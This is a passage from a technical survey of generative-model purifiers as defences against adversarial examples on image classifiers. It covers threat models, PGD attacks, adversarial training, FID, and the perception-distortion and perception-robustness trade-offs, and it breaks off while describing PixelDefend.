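# Generative models as defences against adversarial examples, and the trade-off between image fidelity and robustness

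## Adversarial examples, generative models and how each is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers have studied adversarial examples most closely in image classification, where an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now puts it in another class. A generative model learns the overall make-up of a collection of images well enough to produce new images of the same kind. Since about 2018, researchers have used generative models to defend classifiers, reasoning that a good model of natural images should help to separate the photograph from what the attacker added. A defence has to recover one particular image, or at least its label, while an attacker works against it, so a model that produces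 realistic images may still be a poor defence.

### What the attacker may do

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a trained network $f$, an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ for which $f(x+r)=l$ and the pixel values of $x+r$ stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is too hard in general, so they used an approximate optimiser. It found a barely visible change that produced the wrong label for every image they tried on every network they studied.

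The effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same team added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still labelled correctly. Adversarial changes of around 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) includes direction in its definition, which refers to "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Adversarial examples can also fool networks they were not made for. Examples that Szegedy and colleagues made against one small network fooled a narrower one 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never did.

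A defence needs a stated opponent, or nobody can test it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe such a threat model by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label or one chosen label. The capability is usually a limit on the size of the change, and three ways of measuring size recur in the literature:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
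- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- The l1 norm is the sum of all the absolute changes.

Most published results use the same limits as RobustBench, a public leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the limits are 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. On ImageNet, a much larger set of full-size photographs, the l-infinity limit is 4/255. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so under a limit of 8/255 the attacker can change every value by up to eight steps.

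These limits allow different sets of images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, far above an l2 limit of 0.5. An attacker under that l2 limit can instead change a single value by 0.5, half its range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. Robustness under one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness under another.

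Real attackers need not respect such limits. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited, but defend it because a system that fails even here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are so unrealistically strong that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on small images do not generalise well to larger ones. These are good reasons not to treat a CIFAR-10 score as a forecast of safety in use. They matter less when the benchmark is used to rank defences, which requires only a fixed and demanding test.

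The last part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and gradients (the rates at which the model's error changes with each pixel). A black-box attacker knows less, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates three cases. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target. A score-based attacker can query the target and read its output probabilities, while a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted class.

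Carlini and colleagues hold defences to the white-box standard, following the principle in cryptography that security should not rest on a secret design. They allow a defence to draw fresh random numbers for each input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. This allowance matters for generative defences, many of which are random. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence, including any step that cleans the input. Testing with a weaker attack can make a defence seem more robust than it is. For example, some defences distort the gradients that an attack follows, so the standard attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist and an attacker could find them by another method.

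### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the system classifies correctly with the defence in place. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the limit. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack may cause more errors. Certified methods, such as randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, prove a lower bound.

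Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It starts at or near the clean image and repeats a short cycle: move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss $L$, then pull the result back inside the permitted set $S$ around the original image,

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\right),$$

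where $y$ is the true label and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are forms of PGD with automatic step sizes, another minimises the size of the change, and the last works from the classifier's outputs without gradients.

RobustBench also excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness, and that no standard test handles them reliably. Many generative defences have at least one of these features, so their robust accuracies come from tests that each research group designed itself, and figures from different papers may not be comparable.

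### Adversarial training, the standard defence

The defence against which others have to prove themselves involves no generative model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for each training image $x$ with label $y$ drawn from the data distribution $D$, the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. In practice, PGD approximates this maximum. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images, which adjusts the parameters to classify them correctly. A network with low loss on this objective has no harmful change left inside $S$, as far as the inner search can find.

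Mądry and colleagues thought that projected gradient descent (PGD) usually finds a perturbation close to the worst case. They restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran.

One of the method's two well-known weaknesses is the amount of computation it needs. Taking ten PGD steps for each training batch adds ten forward and backward passes through the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as much work as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than networks that only classify clean images.

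The other weakness is poor transfer to kinds of attack absent from training. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several defences on CIFAR-10, including a large network that Wang and colleagues had trained in 2023 against l-infinity attacks only. That network's accuracy was 93.25% on clean images and 70.72% under l-infinity attack with a limit of 8/255. It fell to 8.48% under l1 attack with a limit of 12, and to 28.98% under l2 attack with a limit of 1. An undefended network of the same architecture had 97.02% clean accuracy and 0.00% under all three attacks.

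The l2 limit in that comparison is twice the usual one, but figures collected in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) suggest that much of the loss comes from a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. At the same l2 limit of 1, a smaller network with l-infinity training kept 19.2% accuracy, while its counterpart with l2 training kept 47.8%. The gap is wider for StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their brightness. Training on StAdv gave 53.9% accuracy against StAdv and 0.1% against l-infinity attacks. This gives generative defences a possible advantage, because they can learn from clean images alone and so need not commit to one kind of attack in advance.

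### Four kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks in competition. As Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) describe it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, the generator turns random numbers into images and the discriminator separates those images from real ones. Training lowers the discriminator's error and, at the same time, changes the generator so as to raise it. The result is a map from random codes to plausible images, with no probability attached to any given image. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which most codes lead to a few kinds of picture and the variety of the real data disappears. (The word "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the networks and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

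An autoregressive model learns to predict each pixel value from the values before it in a fixed order. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image, $p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. The model can therefore compute its exact probability for any image, but it generates new images slowly because it must produce them one value at a time.

An energy-based model learns a function $E(x)$ that should be low for images like the training data and high elsewhere, with $p(x)$ proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. The constant that normalises this into a probability is infeasible to compute because it requires a sum over all possible images. However, the constant is not needed to compare two images or to draw samples with Langevin dynamics, the usual method, which takes many small steps towards lower energy and adds a little random noise at each.

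A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, give the usual formulas. A fixed process mixes a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so that early steps leave the picture almost intact and the last one leaves practically pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number, and training fits it to predict the noise that went in:

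$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{x_0,t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|_2^2 .$$

Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives a one-step estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0 = (x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t))/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. At high noise levels this estimate is blurry, because many images could have produced the same $x_t$. Samplers therefore remove the noise in stages.

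The sampler of denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM) removes a little of the predicted noise at each stage and then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon',$$

where $\beta_t$ is the amount of noise that belongs to step $t$ and $\epsilon'$ is a new random draw. Two runs from the same noisy image end in two different pictures. Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM) use the same trained network but leave out the fresh noise, computing $x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Each starting point then leads to one fixed result, and the sampler can skip most of the stages. A defence that first adds noise to its input and then denoises with DDIM still acts at random, but all of its randomness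 sits in the noise that it adds at the start.

### Realism, and what FID leaves out

Fidelity can mean either realism or faithfulness. Realism is how closely the distribution of a model's images matches that of real images. Faithfulness is how closely an output matches the input it came from. Only realism applies to a model that generates images without an input.

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. One passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and records 2,048 internal features for each image. One then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set and compares them as though both sets followed a Gaussian distribution:

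$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. When Heusel and colleagues damaged real images with increasing amounts of noise, blur or black rectangles, the distance rose steadily.

The score is a rough measure. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that the features are often far from Gaussian, and that networks built for recognition discard much of the texture and sharpness that people notice. Image resizing and JPEG compression can also shift the score, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) cites extreme cases in which degrading the images improved the score. The score also has no absolute scale. *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) compared real microscope images with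 other real ones and obtained values from 2.30 to 8.11, depending on the dataset.

For a defence, the more serious limitation is that FID pools the images before comparing them. Suppose a purifier, a model that cleans inputs before classification, turned every cat in a test set into a lifelike dog and every dog into a lifelike cat. If the set had equal numbers of each, the overall mixture would be unchanged, so FID would stay close to zero even though every label was now wrong. *PerturbBridge* (2026), a paper on generated images of cells, proves a formal version using two hypothetical models. The first gets every label right but shifts an unrelated aspect of appearance by a vector $a$, which gives it an FID of $\|a\|^2$. The second reverses every label but preserves the overall distribution, so its FID is zero. The same construction shows that averaging FID class by class can also favour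 the wrong model.

FID reflects some class information. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that its features are one simple transformation away from the Inception network's class scores, so a generator that produced too many dogs would get a worse score. But the proportion of dogs in a set of images doesn't show whether a particular image labelled "dog" depicts one. Researchers who care about labels measure them separately. *Free-support Wasserstein Resampling in Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), for example, runs a classifier on each generated image and checks the result against the intended class. Measuring faithfulness also requires comparing individual images, for instance by the pixel distance between a purified image and its clean original.

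A generative model can be used in a defence in three ways. It can purify each input, transforming it to remove the effect of an adversarial change before it reaches an existing classifier. If it has learned how probable an image is under each label, it can classify the image itself by choosing the label that best accounts for it. It can also generate extra training images for an adversarially trained classifier, in which case it is not used after training.

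## What purification requires and what image synthesis requires

The same trained generator can be used for both synthesis and purification, but the criteria for success differ. In synthesis, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and succeeds if the distribution of its outputs matches that of real images, so an individual output can be any realistic image. In purification, the model starts from an image that an attacker has altered, and it succeeds if an existing classifier gives the output the clean original's label.

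Training also covers the starting point of synthesis better than that of purification. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, purifies an attacked image by adding noise to it and then running the denoiser of a pretrained diffusion model. Li and colleagues point out that noised adversarial images follow a somewhat different distribution from the noised clean images that the denoiser was trained on. More noise brings the two distributions closer together but also destroys the image's structure, so DiffPure adds noise for only about 100 steps, where synthesis typically uses 1,000. Synthesis avoids this trade-off because it has no original image to preserve. Li and colleagues address the mismatch by retraining the diffusion model on attacked images. They generate the attacks through the classifier because they want to protect its accuracy after purification.

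### The purification objective

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, define purification by its use in classification. If $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an attacked image and $y_{\text{true}}$ is the label of its clean original, the purifier $r$ should solve

$$\max_r \; \hat p\left(y_{\text{true}} \mid r(x_{\text{adv}})\right),$$

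where $\hat p$ is the classifier's probability for a label. Restoring the clean image exactly would be ideal, but Zhang and colleagues consider this almost impossible and also unnecessary, since for classification it is enough that the output has the right label.

A defender cannot optimise this objective directly, because the true label is unknown when the image arrives. Zhang and colleagues replace it with three aims for the purified image:

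- It should have a high likelihood under the distribution of real images, which helps to remove the attacker's change.
- The classifier should be confident about its label, whichever label that is, which helps to preserve the information that classification needs.
- It should stay within a moderate distance of the input, which prevents large changes of content.

The argument for high likelihood is that a classifier estimates the boundary between two classes from nearby training examples, so the estimate fluctuates less where examples are dense. An image in a dense region is therefore less exposed to the accidental errors in the boundary that adversarial changes exploit.

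On this account, earlier purifiers raised likelihood while staying near the input, but did not account for the classifier's confidence. Defense-GAN, a GAN-based purifier from 2018, searches for the generated image closest to the attacked one. The generated images should have a high likelihood, and the search keeps the distance small. In DiffPure, each denoising step moves the image towards higher likelihood. The noise level $t^*$, at which DiffPure stops adding noise and starts to remove it, limits how far the image can move.

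Raising likelihood protects the label only if the classes are well separated. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes on a line, centred at −0.5 and +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classes overlap so much that their combined density has a single peak at 0, on the boundary between them. A point at 0.2 belongs to the right-hand class with a probability of about 55%. A purifier that only raises likelihood pulls the point towards 0, and a little random noise can then push it across the boundary.

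Their remedy is to add the classifier's confidence to the objective, so that the purifier follows the gradient of $\log \hat p(x) + \lambda \log \max_y \hat p(y\mid x)$ instead of $\log \hat p(x)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on confidence. In 100,000 simulated runs starting from 0.2, this generally made the point less likely to end on the wrong side, provided that the classifier was accurate or nearly so. When they distorted the classifier heavily, its confidence became unreliable and $\lambda$ had to be chosen carefully.

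Attackers try to make this guidance unreliable. The extra term rewards confidence in whichever label currently ranks highest, so if the attack has already changed that label, the term pushes the image further into the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues followed 14 attacked images through purification and found that guidance raised confidence in the true label early on and led to correct classification. But they had designed those attacks against the purifier without guidance, so the comparison favours the guided version.

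The method's overall results are also hard to interpret. On 512 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues report 73.05% robust accuracy with guidance and 70.64% for DiffPure. The difference is about 12 images, and they give no error bars because one full test took 18 days. When Li and colleagues used a stronger adaptive attack on DiffPure, its robust accuracy fell to 45.83%, from 71.29% in the original evaluation. They did not test the guided version, so its advantage under a stronger attack is unknown. The objective does not depend on these figures and is still a useful description of what a purifier is for.

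### Realism and faithfulness without robustness

Likelihood corresponds roughly to realism, and distance from the input to faithfulness, although likelihood is a property of a single image and realism of a whole distribution. A purifier can achieve perfect realism or perfect faithfulness and still fail to protect the classifier.

A purifier that returns its input unchanged is perfectly faithful to it, but the attack succeeds exactly as it would without a defence. An ideal purifier, which recovers the clean original, would also score well on faithfulness, because the original is very close to the attacked image. Closeness to the input therefore cannot distinguish the two purifiers. Too strict a limit on distance can even do harm because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, it may keep the purified image inside the region where the attack works.

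At the other extreme, a purifier could ignore its input and return a random real photograph. Its outputs would be perfectly realistic, because they would follow the distribution of real images exactly. The defence would still be worthless, because on a set with ten equally common classes, such as CIFAR-10, the classifier would give the right label only about 10% of the time. No attack could reduce this figure, because the output does not depend on the input.

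A purifier can have a reasonable amount of both properties and still fail, because an image can keep much of its layout and become more realistic while losing the features that identify its class. Zhang and colleagues show a DiffPure output in which a frog has come to look more like a bird. They attribute the change to the noise that DiffPure adds before denoising, which can erase the details that separate two classes. The denoiser then fills in details that are typical of real images but wrong for this one.

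Too much denoising can have a similar effect even when the image still shows the same subject. In the 14 images that Zhang and colleagues followed, the unguided purifier steadily lost information about the true label, and confidence in that label fell sharply after about 90 steps. They also show purified pictures in which an aeroplane has lost a wing and a cat's ears have faded.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

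Research on image restoration describes the conflict between realism and accuracy more exactly. A restorer takes a degraded image $y$, such as a noisy or blurred one, and produces an estimate $\hat x$ of the original $x$. Capital letters denote the corresponding random variables. The theory assumes that the degradation is random and of a known kind. It does not include an attacker, so it describes the denoising part of a purifier better than the whole defence.

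Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, measure a restorer's distortion and its perceptual index. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image and its original, $\mathbb E[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$, where $\Delta$ can be squared error or any other measure of dissimilarity. The perceptual index is the distance between the distributions of real and restored images, $d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$, so a low index means high realism. If this distance is the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, it determines how well an ideal observer can tell whether a single image is real or restored. When both are equally likely, the observer is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X,p_{\hat X})$, which is $\tfrac12$ if the distributions are identical. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) defines realism in the same way and adds the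 number of bits in a compressed image as a third quantity.

The trade-off itself is a statement about the best realism available at a given distortion:

$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X\mid Y}} d(p_X,p_{\hat X}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D .$$

Blau and Michaeli prove that $P(D)$ never rises as the permitted distortion $D$ increases. If $d$ is convex in its second argument, as most common distances are, $P(D)$ is also convex. The curve is then steepest at low distortion, where a small further gain in accuracy requires a large loss of realism. These results hold for every measure of distortion. When they compared 16 methods for enlarging images fourfold, no method combined very low distortion with very high realism on any of the six distortion measures.

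For squared error, the two ends of the trade-off are the posterior mean and a posterior sample. The posterior mean is the average of all the clean images compatible with $y$, weighted by their probabilities. It has the lowest mean squared error of any restorer, but it is usually blurry because an average of valid images is seldom a valid image. A posterior sample is one of those images, drawn at random according to the same probabilities. Over many inputs, posterior samples follow the distribution of real images exactly.

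The price of this realism is twice the mean squared error. Given $y$, the true image $X$ and the sample $\hat X$ are independent draws from the same distribution, with the posterior mean $\mu(y)$ as their common average. The cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\|X-\hat X\|^2=\mathbb E\|X-\mu(Y)\|^2+\mathbb E\|\hat X-\mu(Y)\|^2=2\,\mathbb E\|X-\mu(Y)\|^2 .$$

The original and the posterior sample differ from the average by the same amount, in unrelated directions, so the sample has twice the squared error of the average. Blau and Michaeli conclude that perfect realism never requires more than doubling the squared error. The increase is often smaller, because other perfectly realistic restorers may be more accurate than a posterior sample.

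A third option is to return the single most probable image, which avoids blur but can lose the label. Blau and Michaeli used a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 identical blank images, so blanks were about as common as each digit. As they added more noise, the most probable image was more and more often the blank. A noisy 3 may be compatible with thousands of different 3s, each with a tiny probability, while the entire probability of "blank" belongs to one image. Finding the most probable label requires adding up the probabilities of all the images that carry each label, which a purifier that returns the most probable image does not do.

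### A worked example with two classes

A case with only two possible images makes the consequences for labels easy to calculate. Suppose that a clean image is a single number, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that the two are equally common. A purifier receives $y=x+sn$, where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise and $s$ is its standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the clean value was +1 is

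$$p(y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2y/s^2}} .$$

The best guess is +1 if $y$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. When the truth is +1, this guess is wrong if the noise is below −1. That happens with probability $\Phi(-1/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. A posterior sample is +1 with probability $p(y)$ and −1 otherwise, so its error rate in the same case is the average of $1-p(y)$ over the noise. The posterior mean is $2p(y)-1$, which lies between −1 and +1 and almost never equals either. A classifier that uses only the sign of this mean makes the same decisions as the best guess.

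| Output of the purifier | Squared error, s = 0.5 | Squared error, s = 1 | Wrong label, s = 0.5 | Wrong label, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.069 | 0.450 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Best guess | 0.091 | 0.635 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Posterior sample | 0.137 | 0.899 | 3.4% | 22.5% |

The posterior sample has exactly twice the squared error of the posterior mean at both noise levels. It also gets about 1.5 times as many labels wrong at the lower noise level and 1.4 times as many at the higher one. The extra errors come from ambiguous inputs. If $s=1$ and $y=0.5$, the clean value was +1 with probability 73%, so the best guess, +1, is wrong 27% of the time. A posterior sample is wrong when its sign differs from that of the clean value, which happens 39% of the time.

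The posterior mean is completely unrealistic in this example, since real images are never fractions, but it preserves the label as well as anything can. This advantage may not carry over in full to image classifiers, which need more than a sign and may handle blurred images badly if they were trained on sharp photographs. Some evidence suggests that it carries over in part. When Li and colleagues replaced 100 DDIM denoising steps with a single step, which yields a blurrier estimate, clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points.

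Outputs can be realistic without the extra errors. The best guess produces +1 and −1 equally often, as the real data do, so it is perfectly realistic, and it also makes the fewest label errors. Blau and Michaeli use the same two points to show a setting where accuracy and realism coincide. They may no longer coincide if some clean values are also 0. With noise of standard deviation 1, the best guess never returns 0 if zeros are less than about 60% as common as +1s, so its outputs do not match the data.

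A purifier could choose the most probable label and then return a random real image with that label. If it chose each label as often as that label occurs in the data, its outputs would be perfectly realistic and no other method would make fewer label errors. Its squared error would be high, however, because the returned image might share only its class with the original. How much a purifier loses by sampling depends on how it samples and how ambiguous its input is.

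The noise level matters more than the choice of output. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the best guess's errors by seven, and no denoiser can recover what the noise has erased. On real images, Zhang and colleagues report 96.09% clean accuracy for an undefended classifier and 89.02% with DiffPure in front of it. The two-point example has no attacker, so it shows only how noise reduces accuracy. Noise can also mask an attacker's change, which matters when the classifier is sensitive to details that have little to do with the class.

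### The perception-robustness trade-off

A restorer can also be sensitive to small changes in its own input. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, studied restorers that always return the same output for the same input, $\hat X=f(Y)$. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(y_1)-f(y_2)\|\le K\|y_1-y_2\|$$

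for every pair of possible inputs. With $K=100$, a tiny change in the input can become a change up to 100 times as large in the output.

Their result concerns restorers that are both realistic and consistent. A restorer is consistent if its input is a plausible degraded version of its output. If the degradation shrinks an image, for example, shrinking the restored image should give back the input. To cover random degradations as well, Ohayon and colleagues combine both properties in one distance, the Wasserstein distance $W_p$ between the distribution of pairs (restored image, input) and that of pairs (original image, input). $W_p$ measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. It is zero only if the restorer is perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent. A posterior sampler achieves a distance of zero.

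The theorem assumes that the degradation is not invertible, so that some inputs are compatible with more than one original. Then for any chosen ceiling on $W_p$ there are positive constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ such that every deterministic restorer below the ceiling satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W_p\left(p_{X,Y},\,p_{\hat X,Y}\right)}}-m_2 .$$

As the restorer approaches perfect realism and consistency, $W_p$ goes to zero and the Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

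The proof starts from two groups of originals that are at least $\beta$ apart and are both compatible with the same input $y$. If $W_p$ is small, nearly every true pair (original, input) must be close to a pair from the restorer. The restorer must therefore map some input near $y$ close to one group and another input near $y$ close to the other. These two inputs are very close together but their outputs are nearly $\beta$ apart, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is large.

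In the two-class example, at $s=1$ and $y=0.5$, a posterior sampler returns +1 in 73% of cases and −1 in 27%. A deterministic function can return only one value at each input, but it can imitate the sampler by alternating rapidly between the two, with +1 on 73% of the line near 0.5 and −1 on the rest. Finer alternation improves the imitation, but it also means that an attacker needs only a tiny shift to reach the nearest stretch with the wrong value.

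Ohayon and colleagues looked for the effect in 14 methods for enlarging images fourfold. They changed each input by at most one brightness step per pixel and measured the average change in the output. Methods whose input-output pairs looked more like real pairs tended to be more sensitive. The main plots omit methods far from the trade-off curve, which makes the pattern look tidier than it is, but the appendix includes the full set. The comparison also uses an adapted FID instead of the theorem's Wasserstein distance, so it supports the general prediction but does not test the bound.

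Another of their experiments is closer to purification, because the restored image goes to a classifier. They shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise, and restored them with GFPGAN, a deterministic model that produces sharp, realistic faces. They then altered the small images, by at most 16 brightness steps per pixel, to make a classifier label the restored faces "female". A separate classifier gave that label to 63.3% of the restored faces before the attack and 72.2% after it. The attack also added make-up or jewellery to some of the restored faces.

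For comparison, they trained another network, RRDB, to minimise average pixel error, which gives blurry faces. Under the same kind of attack, its share of faces labelled "female" went from 59.1% to 56.9%, so the attack failed. The two networks differed less under an attack on apparent age, where the average predicted age rose by 6.5 years with GFPGAN and by 3.9 years with RRDB. Blur reduced the attacker's influence on these labels but did not remove it. The inputs were also far more degraded than those of a typical purifier, so a wider range of faces could fit each one.

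The theorem does not cover restorers that draw fresh random numbers. A posterior sampler can be perfectly realistic and consistent while its output probabilities change gradually. In the two-class example, the slope of $p(y)$ is at most $1/(2s^2)$, so at $s=1$ a shift of 0.1 changes the probability of either label by at most five percentage points. Many diffusion purifiers, including those that denoise with DDIM, are random because they first add noise that the attacker cannot predict. The theorem therefore does not imply that they must be fragile, although randomness alone does not make them robust.

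A classifier also does not need everything that the theorem assumes. Ohayon and colleagues describe a deterministic restorer that is realistic and stable but not consistent. If $X$ and the noise are both standard Gaussian, the rule $\hat X=Y/\sqrt2$ gives outputs with exactly the right distribution and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.71. Its mean squared error is 0.59, against 0.50 for the posterior mean and 1.00 for a posterior sample. The rule is inconsistent because it leaves part of the noise in the output, so the noise it removes depends on the image it returns. This is a defect in a denoiser, but it does not harm a classifier that ignores the remaining noise.

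The Lipschitz constant also measures changes in the image, which may be large without changing the label. If all the clean images compatible with an input show the same kind of animal, accuracy does not depend on which one the purifier returns. In the two-class example, the best guess jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite, yet no rule makes fewer label errors. Such jumps reduce robust accuracy only when they change the label and many inputs lie close enough for the attacker to push them across.

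## Purifiers built on GANs, autoregressive models and energy-based models

Before diffusion models became the usual choice, researchers built purifiers on GANs, autoregressive models and energy-based models. A GAN-based purifier replaces the input with the nearest image the generator can produce. An autoregressive purifier adjusts the pixels one at a time towards more probable values, and an energy-based purifier moves the image towards lower energy in many small random steps. All three work best when the process stops early, and would protect the classifier badly or not at all if it ran until it fully met its formal objective.

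### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, start from a generator $G$ trained only on clean images. For an input $x$, they look for the code $z$ whose generated image is closest to it,

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and pass $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. Their reasoning is that a generator that has only learned clean images should not be able to reproduce the attacker's change, so the nearest generated image should leave it out.

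No formula gives $z^*$, so the defence searches for it by gradient descent. Because the error has many local minima, the search starts from $R$ random codes, takes $L$ steps from each to reduce the pixel error, and uses the closest image it finds. Most experiments use $L=200$ and $R=10$. The time per image grows roughly in proportion to $L$. With ten restarts, 50 steps took 0.17 seconds on a single graphics card.

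Accuracy depends heavily on the number of restarts. On MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues tested adversarial examples made on a substitute network, with brightness changes limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 steps per search, accuracy rose from 53.3% with one starting point to 94.6% with twenty. A single start gave only 70.4% even on clean images, presumably because the search often ended at the wrong digit.

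With ten restarts, increasing the number of steps $L$ from 25 to 1,600 raised clean accuracy on MNIST from 92.7% to 99.6%, but accuracy under attack peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and then fell to 90.8%. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce part of the adversarial change as well as the digit. Solving the search problem more accurately can therefore make the purifier worse on attacked images.

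The defence also depends on what the generator can represent. A perfect generator could reconstruct every clean image almost exactly, so it would make no difference whether the classifier was trained on original images or on reconstructions. This was nearly true on MNIST, where clean accuracy at 200 steps was 97.1% for a classifier trained on originals and 98.6% for one trained on reconstructions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the figures were 83.7% and 91.5%. The generator had evidently lost details that the classifier trained on originals relied on.

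Accuracy under the transferred attack was also much lower for clothes, at about 51% for the better of the two. The size of the attack explains part of this drop, since a change of 0.3 makes some of the clothes hard for a person to recognise. The most demanding images in the study were 64 × 64 photographs of faces, which the classifier only had to sort by gender.

Samangouei and colleagues also reported good results when the attacker knew the whole defence. One MNIST classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under a single-step gradient attack. They credited the search loop, because the attacker has to trace the gradient back through all $L$ steps, which becomes impractical when $L$ is large. But making one way of finding adversarial examples difficult does not show that none exist.

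### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie in low-probability regions, where the classifier has seen few training images. To test this, they trained PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, on clean images and computed the likelihood of attacked ones. The likelihood was typically several orders of magnitude lower than for clean images, even though the model had no information about the attack or the classifier.

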